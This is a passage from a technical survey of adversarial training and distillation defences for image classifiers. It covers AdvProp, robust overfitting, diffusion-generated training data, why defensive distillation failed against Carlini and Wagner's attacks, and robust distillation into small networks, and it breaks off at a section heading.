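Their full method, AdvProp, changes batch normalisation, in which a layer subtracts each value's average over the current batch (at test time, a stored average) and then rescales the result. Suppose a value averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones. In an equal mixture, the layer subtracts 2, which is wrong for both kinds. AdvProp therefore gives the network a second, auxiliary set of these layers. Each training step runs as follows:

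1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack the network with the auxiliary layers switched on, to make an adversarial copy of each image.
3. Pass the clean images through the network with the main layers, and the adversarial copies through it with the auxiliary layers. All other layers are the same in both passes.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed. Xie and colleagues removed them, and the deployed network uses only the main ones.

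EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.2% accuracy with AdvProp, 0.7 points higher than with normal training. B3 gained at most 0.2 points. B7 gained more on unusual images. Its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen for their difficulty. On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 common kinds of distortion, its error score fell from 59.4 to 52.9.

The separate layers matter less for some networks than for others. Even with shared batch normalisation, B7 reached 85.1% when trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The same mixture lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. Small networks also did better with weaker attacks. B0 reached 77.6% with a one-step attack and a budget of 1, compared with 77.1% with five steps and a budget of 4.

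Xie and colleagues report accuracy on clean images and on naturally difficult or distorted ones, but not the deployed network's accuracy under attack. These results do not test security, so they do not justify counting AdvProp as a defence.

AdvProp also takes seven times as much compute as normal training, because each pass on a clean image requires five more to attack it and another to train on the result. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) reduced this to the level of normal training. They attacked only about a fifth of the images, used one attack step from a random start, and reused the attack's computation to update the weights. They also shortened training slightly to offset the remaining extra work.

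| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 76.2% | 58.5 | 1× |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 77.0% | 52.0 | 7× |
| AdvProp, five-step attack, cut to 15 epochs | 66.8% | 66.2 | 1× |
| Fast AdvProp | 76.5% | 56.4 | 1× |

Fast AdvProp kept a little over a third of the gain in clean accuracy and about a third of the gain on distorted images.

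### Clean images can weaken the defence

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, measured how training on clean images as well as attacked ones affects robustness. They trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet using a 30-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 16. They kept the number of attacked images in each batch fixed and varied the number of clean ones. The test attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that succeeds with any wrong answer.

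| Clean images, as a share of the attacked ones | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Removing all the clean images raised accuracy under the long attack by 18.3 points, though the trend was not steady and accuracy was lowest at 60%. Under the short, ten-step attack, the equal mixture scored slightly higher than training on attacked images alone, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have chosen the weaker defence.

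Training on the mixture also depended much more on a strong attack than training on attacked images alone. When Xie and Yuille trained with a five-step attack instead of a 30-step one, accuracy under the long attack fell to 0.0% with the equal mixture but only to 35.9% with attacked images alone. This may partly explain why Kurakin and colleagues, who mixed clean and attacked images in every minibatch, could not make iterative training work on ImageNet.

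Shared batch normalisation caused most of the damage. The equal mixture reached 38.3% accuracy under the long attack when clean and attacked images had separate normalisation layers, as in AdvProp, and 39.0% with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image alone. Xie and Yuille note that mixing does less harm with smaller perturbation budgets or on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, where clean and attacked images differ less.

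But a network with separate layers has to use one set at test time, because nobody knows in advance whether an image is adversarial. The network's clean accuracy was 79.3% with the clean layers and 64.4% with the adversarial layers, and the 38.3% under attack applies only to the adversarial layers. AdvProp deploys the clean layers, for which Xie and Yuille give no accuracy under attack either.

### Bringing the two kinds of image together

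AdvProp keeps clean and attacked images apart, while Song and colleagues tried to make the network represent them alike. They treated the problem as domain adaptation, which means making a model trained on one kind of data work on another. A one-step attack supplies only a few examples of attacked images, all at the edge of the allowed perturbation, so a network can learn to handle those and fail on the rest.

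Their method, ATDA, starts with the ordinary losses on clean and one-step adversarial images. It then adds three terms, computed from the logits and multiplied by 1/3:

- The mean term is the average absolute difference between the mean logits of the clean images and those of the attacked images. It is zero when both groups have the same centre.
- The covariance term compares how the logits vary together. If the logits for "cat" and "dog" tend to rise together on clean images but not on attacked ones, this term is large.
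- The margin term uses the labels. It keeps a running centre for each class and penalises an image, clean or attacked, whose logits are closer to the centre of a wrong class than to that of the right one.

The first two terms compare whole groups, so they could be small even if attacked cat images ended up where clean dog images are. The margin term guards against this. TRADES instead compares each image with its own attacked version.

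Song and colleagues then tested the networks with attacks they had not used in training. The table compares ATDA with one-step training that uses the same mixture but not the added terms. The momentum attack takes many steps and combines the current gradient with earlier ones.

| Dataset (ℓ∞ budget) | Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (0.1) | One-step training | 90.9% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
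| | ATDA | 85.5% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (4/255) | One-step training | 86.2% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| | ATDA | 84.8% | 58.1% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (4/255) | One-step training | 58.7% | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| | ATDA | 61.6% | 26.2% | 27.3% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, one-step training gave 88.8% accuracy under FGSM but 7.4% under PGD, a gap expected from gradient masking. ATDA removed most of it. When Song and colleagues added ATDA's terms to PGD training, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.0% to 60.2% on CIFAR-10 but fell by one percentage point on Fashion-MNIST.

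The new attacks are similar to FGSM in that they all follow the gradient and stay within the same ℓ∞ budget, which for CIFAR-10 was half the usual size. The results also predate AutoAttack, so they do not establish protection against other kinds of attack.

### Robust overfitting

All of these methods reuse the same training images, and adversarial training stops benefiting from them sooner than ordinary training does. With ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or holds steady even after the network fits its training data perfectly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting.

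"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" reports that robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled learning-rate cut at epoch 100, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The decline also occurred with ℓ2 budgets, with TRADES and at every network width tested. The decline was gradual, unlike the abrupt catastrophic overfitting of one-step training.

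The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the best version of the network. On a smaller network, the version they kept had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the best version chosen using the test results (53.3%).

Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over standard adversarial training came from early stopping. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% for TRADES, using a network saved before the decline. When Rice and colleagues also stopped standard PGD training early, with the same architecture and test attack, they got 57.7%.

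*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces the decline to images that are hard to learn, such as unusual members of a class or images with wrong labels. An attack makes these images even harder. Suppose it lowers a linear classifier's score by 1. The probability of the wrong class rises from 2% to 5% for an easy image with a score of +4, but from 27% to 50% for a hard image with a score of +1. The network can then fit the hard image only by memorising its label, which doesn't help it classify new images.

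Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. After the learning rate dropped, accuracy under attack on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images stayed the same. Removing hard images from the later part of training raised robust accuracy by more than the same step raised clean accuracy in ordinary training. Since it is difficult to know how many images to remove, Lee and colleagues instead softened the training labels, more so for harder images.

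### Ordinary augmentation

Standard augmentation did not seem to help at first. Rice and colleagues tried cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and mixup, which blends two images and their labels. By the end of training, robust accuracy was 51.2% with cutout and 50.9% with mixup, both below the 53.1% from early stopping. The one clear improvement came from adding 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, which gave 59.8% when combined with early stopping.

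Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation does help when combined with weight averaging. This technique keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← 0.999 · θ′ + 0.001 · θ

The averaged copy of the network is used for testing. It works somewhat like a vote among recent versions of the network, so it improves most when those versions are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, which harms the average. Augmentation that prevents this decline lets the average keep improving.

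The best method was CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a patch from another. With weight averaging, it raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points over ordinary cropping on a mid-sized network. Mixup added only 0.91 points. The best CIFAR-10 model reached 60.07% without outside data, 2.93 points above the previous record.

### Generated images

Larger gains came from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training set alone. They generated images for chosen classes, so each image came with a label, and attacked these images during training just as they attacked the originals. Generated images made up 70% of each batch when they used one million of them, and 80% when they used more. The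 rest of each batch was original images.

This eliminated robust overfitting. With 50 million generated images, the largest network reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best model of the same architecture without outside data reached 66.11%, using 100 million images from an older generator. The quality of the generator therefore seemed to matter as well as the number of images.

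The generator's own training data also affects robust accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. A generator trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. Much of that larger gain probably came from the extra real photographs used to train the generator.

Generated images also help when robustness is measured by proof instead of by running particular attacks. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports gains of up to 5.28 points in certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out every successful attack within the budget. By late 2025, according to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), all the top models on RobustBench's adversarial leaderboards used generated data.

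Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use what the generator has learned internally. They feed a slightly noisy copy of each training image to a frozen diffusion model and record its internal activations. An added loss term then trains the classifier to produce similar activations when it receives the attacked image. The generator plays no part once training is over. Their comparison on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, includes these results:

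| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| None, with matched activations | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 200 | 89.18% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
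| 50 million | Vision transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 50 million, with matched activations | Vision transformer | 2,000 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

The rows also differ in architecture and training length, so the number of images does not account for the whole rise from 55% to 72%. Matching the activations added 2.4 points without generated images but only 0.7 points with 50 million of them.

It is less clear why generated images work so well. Most researchers have credited their realism, but Huang, Chen and Lin suggest that realism may not be the main reason, citing earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. That would fit the findings of Lee and colleagues, since a network has less to memorise when most of its training images are easy. Wang and colleagues had also selected their one million CIFAR-10 images from five million, keeping those that an ordinary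 classifier scored highest.

The benefit extends to ImageNet but is smaller there. Huang, Chen and Lin started from a pretrained ConvNeXt-B network and reached 49.40% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255 with adversarial training alone. Adding four million generated images raised this to 54.34%, and matching the activations raised it to 56.42%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 71.91% to 76.30%.

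## Why did defensive distillation fail?

Defensive distillation trains a network without the attacks that adversarial training runs at every step. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a network twice on the same images. The second version resisted almost every attack they tried, with little change in accuracy on clean images. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that the network still had adversarial examples and that the earlier attacks had failed to find them largely for numerical reasons.

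### Training at a high temperature

Researchers first used distillation to compress models by training a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. Papernot and colleagues used two networks of the same size because they wanted robustness instead of compression.

Their method relies on the softmax temperature, T, which divides the logits before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

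The standard softmax has T = 1. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Logits of 4 and 0 give 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 60% and 40% at T = 10.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the training images through this network at the same temperature and record the probabilities. These "soft labels" replace the ordinary ones.
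3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

A badly written 7 that looks like a 1 might get a soft label of 60% "7" and 40% "1", whereas the ordinary label would push the network towards 100% "7". Papernot and colleagues argued that soft labels keep the network from fitting each training image too tightly, so its output should change more smoothly nearby. They also acknowledged that the second network's training loss is lowest when its outputs match those of the first. Perfect training would therefore only reproduce the first network, so any benefit had to come from imperfect training.

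Their main argument concerned the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output probability changes with each pixel. For class i and pixel j, the entry is

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σₗ pₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

Papernot and colleagues concluded from the factor 1/T that a higher temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input if the logits stay fixed. But the deployed network runs at T = 1, where the factor disappears. They suggested that training stores the lower sensitivity in the weights, which do not change when the temperature does. They called this an intuition and left the formal analysis to future work.

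### The reported results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It uses the Jacobian to find the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class, changes them by a large amount and repeats. They counted an attack as a failure if it needed to change more than 112 input values, which is one-seventh of an MNIST image. For each network, they took 100 test images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes.

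| Distillation temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature. Distillation at T = 1 had little effect, so the protection depended on the high temperature.

Distillation shrank the gradients that the attack follows by factors of up to 10³⁰. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images after distillation at T = 100, compared with eight before. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network. However, they ran their experiments in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so many of these gradients were close to rounding to zero.

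### What happens when the temperature returns to 1

The classifier of 3s and 7s shows where such tiny gradients come from. It gave one image of a 7 a score of +4, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. The score can be written as the difference between two logits, 2 for "7" and −2 for "3".

Suppose the same classifier learns at T = 100. The softmax now divides the logits by 100, so to reach 98% the classifier has to learn logits of 200 and −200. It can do this by making every weight 100 times larger. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits remain at 200 and −200, and the probability of a 3 becomes

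exp(−200) / (exp(200) + exp(−200)) ≈ exp(−400) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴

A 32-bit computer stores this probability as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a pixel is the pixel's weight times the probability, divided by T, so it also rounds to zero.

| | Ordinary training, run at T = 1 | Trained at T = 100, run at T = 100 | Trained at T = 100, run at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for "7" and "3" | 2 and −2 | 200 and −200 | 200 and −200 |
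| Probability of "3" | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| Size of the loss gradient for an average pixel | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 10⁻¹⁷³ |
| Smallest ε that flips the answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last row is the same throughout because the answer flips where the two logits are equal, and dividing both by the same number does not move that point. The attacker needs to overcome a score of 400 instead of 4, but each pixel now moves the score 100 times as far.

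The table also shows two errors in the Jacobian argument. The logits grow during training, which cancels the factor 1/T, so the first two columns have the same gradient. Even with fixed logits, a higher temperature can increase the gradient, as the last two columns show.

Real networks behave much like this example. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average in an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. The 2015 results also showed a sign of saturation. Papernot and colleagues reported an average confidence of 81.06% for their CIFAR-10 network distilled at T = 20, counting every wrong answer as zero. Its accuracy was 81.39%, so its average confidence on correct answers was above 99%.

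### The first break and the reply

Papernot and colleagues had written that it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of distillation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, exploited it by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradient during the attack. The division does not change the predicted class, so the resulting images still fooled the deployed network.

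They also made two smaller changes to JSMA. They took the gradient of the softmax output instead of the logits, and they simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The original rule multiplies a pixel's effect on the target class by its combined effect on all the others, whereas theirs subtracts one from the other. The simpler rule also let them choose pixels one at a time instead of in pairs, which made the search hundreds of times faster.

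Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed slightly more pixels. Carlini and Wagner noted that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. Still, the results provided no evidence that distillation had made the network harder to fool.

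In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported new results in favour of the method. The 2015 paper had left open whether distillation would stop other attacks, including FGSM. On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.3 fooled an ordinary network on 88.03% of images, but fooled a network distilled at T = 100 on fewer than 1.5%.

This answered the question about the standard form of FGSM, but the report did not test or mention Carlini and Wagner's attack. FGSM also fails when the gradient rounds to zero, because zero has no sign and the attack leaves the pixel unchanged.

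However, rounding does not fully explain the FGSM result. Carlini and Wagner later wrote that FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T, and that they were "unable to explain this phenomenon." But their stronger attacks soon found adversarial examples well within the same budget.

### Attacks that do not use the softmax

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then designed three new attacks, one for each common measure of change: ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts the pixels that change. The ℓ2 attack looks for the change δ that minimises

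‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here t is the attacker's target class. The first term keeps the change small. With κ = 0, the second term is positive while some other class has a higher logit than t, and zero otherwise. The attack tries different values of c to find the smallest one that works.

Because f compares logits directly, it has no exponentials that can round to zero. In the example of the 7, with "3" as the target, f is 400 and its gradient for an average pixel is 5. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the one based on cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, was among the worst.

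The other two attacks build on the same idea. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time restoring the pixel that contributes least and excluding it from further changes, until the ℓ2 attack fails. The ℓ∞ attack penalises every pixel that has changed by more than a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold.

All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, on both ordinary and distilled networks. The table shows the average change to an image needed for the network to assign it to a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

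| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (ℓ0) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled distilled MNIST networks at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.18, well below the 0.3 that Papernot and McDaniel had allowed FGSM. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no robustness. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances by about 80%. Even so, the resulting ℓ∞ distance of 0.023 is about 6/255, which is within the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

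They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the average distance to the adversarial examples found by the ℓ2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (correlation coefficient −0.05).

Adversarial examples also transferred to distilled networks. Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until the target class's logit leads all others by κ, so the network under attack misclassifies the resulting examples with high confidence. At κ = 40, examples made on an ordinary MNIST network nearly always transferred to the distilled one, while κ = 20 was enough between two ordinary networks. Papernot and colleagues' work on black-box attacks had also evaded defensive distillation, using examples made on a substitute network.

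An attack that uses only the predicted label gives the most direct check on how far away the adversarial examples are, because misleading gradients or probabilities can't affect it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise. It then makes small random moves towards the original image and keeps only those that leave the answer wrong. The typical final distance from the original was about 8% larger for a distilled network than for an ordinary one on MNIST, and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. As in Carlini and Wagner's results, distillation moved the boundary a little, but far too little to explain the fall in JSMA's success rate.

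Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original method and attributed this partly to gradient masking. Their new version keeps T = 1 throughout. It runs the first network many times with random units switched off, measures how much the logits vary, and trains the second network to put uncertain inputs in an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST, it handled many small perturbations correctly, but clean accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's could still evade it at some settings. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

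### Lessons for evaluation

Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a defence to find out why existing attacks fail against it, since the cause may be superficial and easy to work around. They also recommended running a strong attack directly on the defended model, and checking that high-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended model do not transfer to it.

When a defended model gives very confident outputs, its evaluation should also check the scale of its logits. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier of film reviews against an attack that replaces words. Changing only the finished model's temperature raised its accuracy under attack from 17.8% to 54.4%. An attacker can undo this by choosing a temperature that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on clean text, attacking the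 rescaled model and using the altered texts against the original. This brought accuracy back to 17.8%. A text version of Latorre and colleagues' corrected adversarial training had the same problem, and its accuracy under attack fell from 56.5% to 18.4% when the attacker adjusted the temperature.

Raina and colleagues found a smaller benefit that remained after this check. Training an ordinary text classifier at T = 200, without distillation, raised its accuracy under the same attack from 18.8% to 26.8%.

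Researchers still report very high robustness from temperature alone. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network at T = 100 and tested it at T = 1. It kept 94.29% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, while a network trained at T = 1 fell to 0%. That is more than 20 points above the best AutoAttack results from adversarial training with 50 million generated images. Under a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the T = 100 network's accuracy was 37.32%. Even this figure is probably too high, because the same attack left the T = 1 network with 19.19% accuracy, compared with 0% under PGD.

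Xuan and colleagues attribute the result to a weakness in untargeted PGD and acknowledge that the network does not resist targeted attacks. They ran the attacks at T = 1 to avoid weakening the gradients, but T = 1 saturates the softmax of a network trained at T = 100. Running PGD again with the logits divided by 100 would show how much of the 94.29% is due to saturation.

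## Can a small network inherit robustness from a large one?

Adversarial training works best on large networks because robustness takes extra capacity, but phones, cars and drones often have room only for small ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy under AutoAttack for three networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10: 53.1% for a Wide ResNet with 46 million weights, 49.2% for ResNet-18 with 11 million, and 47.2% for MobileNetV2, a network for mobile devices with 2.3 million.

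Robust distillation is meant to close this gap by training a small network (the student) to copy the outputs of a large, adversarially trained one (the teacher). Papernot and colleagues' defensive distillation also trained one network to copy another's outputs, but the network being copied was not robust.

### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced the method known as ARD. Its loss is

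α · t² · KL(Sₜ(x + δ), Tₜ(x)) + (1 − α) · L(Sₜ(x), y)

Here S and T are the class probabilities of the student and the teacher, t is the softmax temperature, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in TRADES. The factor t² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Attack the student with ten steps of PGD, using the correct labels, to find δ.
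2. Compute the teacher's probabilities on the clean images.
3. Update the student so that its probabilities on the attacked images move towards the teacher's probabilities on the clean ones.

The teacher's weights never change, and no attack targets the teacher. Goldblum and colleagues also tried training the student to match the teacher's outputs on the attacked images, but both clean and robust accuracy fell.

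The second term of the loss trains the student on clean images with the correct labels. Most experiments use α = 1, which removes this term. With α = 0.95, one student's clean accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.7%, but its accuracy under PGD attack fell from 50.4% to 46.3%.

The CIFAR-10 experiments make it possible to separate the teacher's effect from the attack's. The student is always MobileNetV2, and the test is 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

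| Teacher | Student trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard adversarial training) | Attacked images | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Clean images | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Attacked images | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | Clean images | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | Attacked images | 79.5% | 50.2% |
| Robust Wide ResNet | Clean images | 85.6% | 21.7% |
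| Robust Wide ResNet | Attacked images | 82.6% | 50.4% |

Most of the student's robustness comes from attacking it during training, since even a teacher with no robustness produced a student with 44.6% robust accuracy. A robust teacher added about six points. Training the student to copy its teacher on clean images alone can pass on some robustness, but unreliably. The Wide ResNet teacher was more robust than the other teacher, at 56.6% against 44.5%, yet its student was much less robust than the other's. On CIFAR-100, the student of an adversarially trained Wide ResNet reached only 1.3% this way, while ARD brought the student to 27.6%, close to the teacher's 28.4%.

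The student of the robust ResNet-18 also outperformed its teacher by nearly six points, but the teacher was a weak baseline. It was less robust than a MobileNetV2 with a fifth of its weights and the same kind of training, perhaps because of robust overfitting.

### Soft labels throughout

ARD still uses the correct labels to attack the student and in its clean-image term. Zi and colleagues replaced them with the teacher's probabilities everywhere, in a method they called RSLAD. The student minimises

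(1 − α) · KL(S(x), T(x)) + α · KL(S(x′), T(x))

and the attack looks for the image x′ within the budget that makes KL(S(x′), T(x)) as large as possible. The attack therefore pushes the student's output away from the teacher's instead of away from the correct label. RSLAD needs no raised temperature.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, using the best version of each network saved during training.

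| Training method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.8% | 46.3% | 21.8% | 24.7% |
| TRADES | 49.2% | 47.2% | 23.9% | 24.2% |
| ARD | 49.2% | 48.3% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| RSLAD | 51.5% | 50.2% | 26.7% | 26.1% |
| The teacher itself | 53.1% | 53.1% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

On CIFAR-10, RSLAD closed more than half of the robustness gap between TRADES and the teacher, and its clean accuracy was no lower than that of TRADES. ARD did no better than TRADES for ResNet-18 on the same dataset. Part of RSLAD's lead over ARD came from training for 300 epochs instead of 200. When Zi and colleagues trained ARD for 300 epochs too, it reached 49.7%. Adding only RSLAD's attack raised this to 50.4%, adding only its training loss raised it to 49.9%, and adding both gave RSLAD's full 51.5%.

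Soft labels help only if they come from a robust network. When Zi and colleagues ran RSLAD with an ordinary network's probabilities, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 42.9%, compared with 47.9% when they used the correct labels smoothed by a fixed amount.

### Why do more robust teachers often produce worse students?

Zi and colleagues also distilled six teachers of increasing size into ResNet-18. The student's robustness rose with teacher size up to Wide ResNet-34-10, about four times the student's size, and then fell. They called this robust saturation and suggested that the larger teachers were too complex for the student to imitate. However, they trained the four smaller teachers with TRADES and took the two largest from other researchers, so the teachers differed in more than size.

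A broader comparison does not support a capacity gap. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled each of 15 public RobustBench teachers into ResNet-18 with six methods, including ARD and RSLAD. The table shows seven of the teachers. The same student trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

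| Teacher's architecture | Weights (millions) | Teacher under AutoAttack | Attacks that transfer to the teacher | Student under AutoAttack, average of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-94-16 | 366 | 73.7% | 20% | 43.2% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 267 | 70.7% | 37% | 46.4% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 267 | 64.2% | 68% | 50.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 36 | 63.4% | 15% | 42.1% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 36 | 59.5% | 65% | 48.5% |
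| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 46 | 56.9% | 98% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 55.5% | 37% | 45.4% |

Teachers with the same architecture produced students up to six points apart. A student taught by a ResNet-18, which is no larger than the student, did worse than one trained without a teacher. The teacher in the second row, which Wang and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images, produced students no more robust than those trained with TRADES alone.

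Lee and Chung proposed that the transfer of attacks from student to teacher matters instead. They attacked the student and gave the resulting image to the teacher. They counted the attack as transferable if the teacher's output on that image was at least as close, in KL divergence, to its output under an attack designed for the teacher as to its output on the clean image. The share of images whose attacks transfer tracks the student's robustness far better than the teacher's size or robustness does.

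But the correlation does not show that transfer is the cause. In ARD and RSLAD, the student copies only the teacher's outputs on clean images, so whether an attack would also mislead the teacher cannot affect the training directly. An experiment by Lee and Chung gives transfer some support. Using the Wide ResNet-94-16 teacher, they trained on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, then continued on either a subset or the full set. Continuing on the 4,839 transferable images gave 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.1% for the other 45,161 and 44.4% for all 50,000. About a tenth of the data was nearly as useful as the full set for this later training, although the differences are small.

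The ineffective teachers were also more confident. On images attacked through the student, they still gave nearly all the probability to one class, while the effective teachers spread it more widely. To test the effect of confidence directly, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the correct label into an effective teacher's outputs. As the outputs became more confident, students trained on different halves of the data disagreed more about attacked images, and robust overfitting increased.

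### Images the student cannot learn

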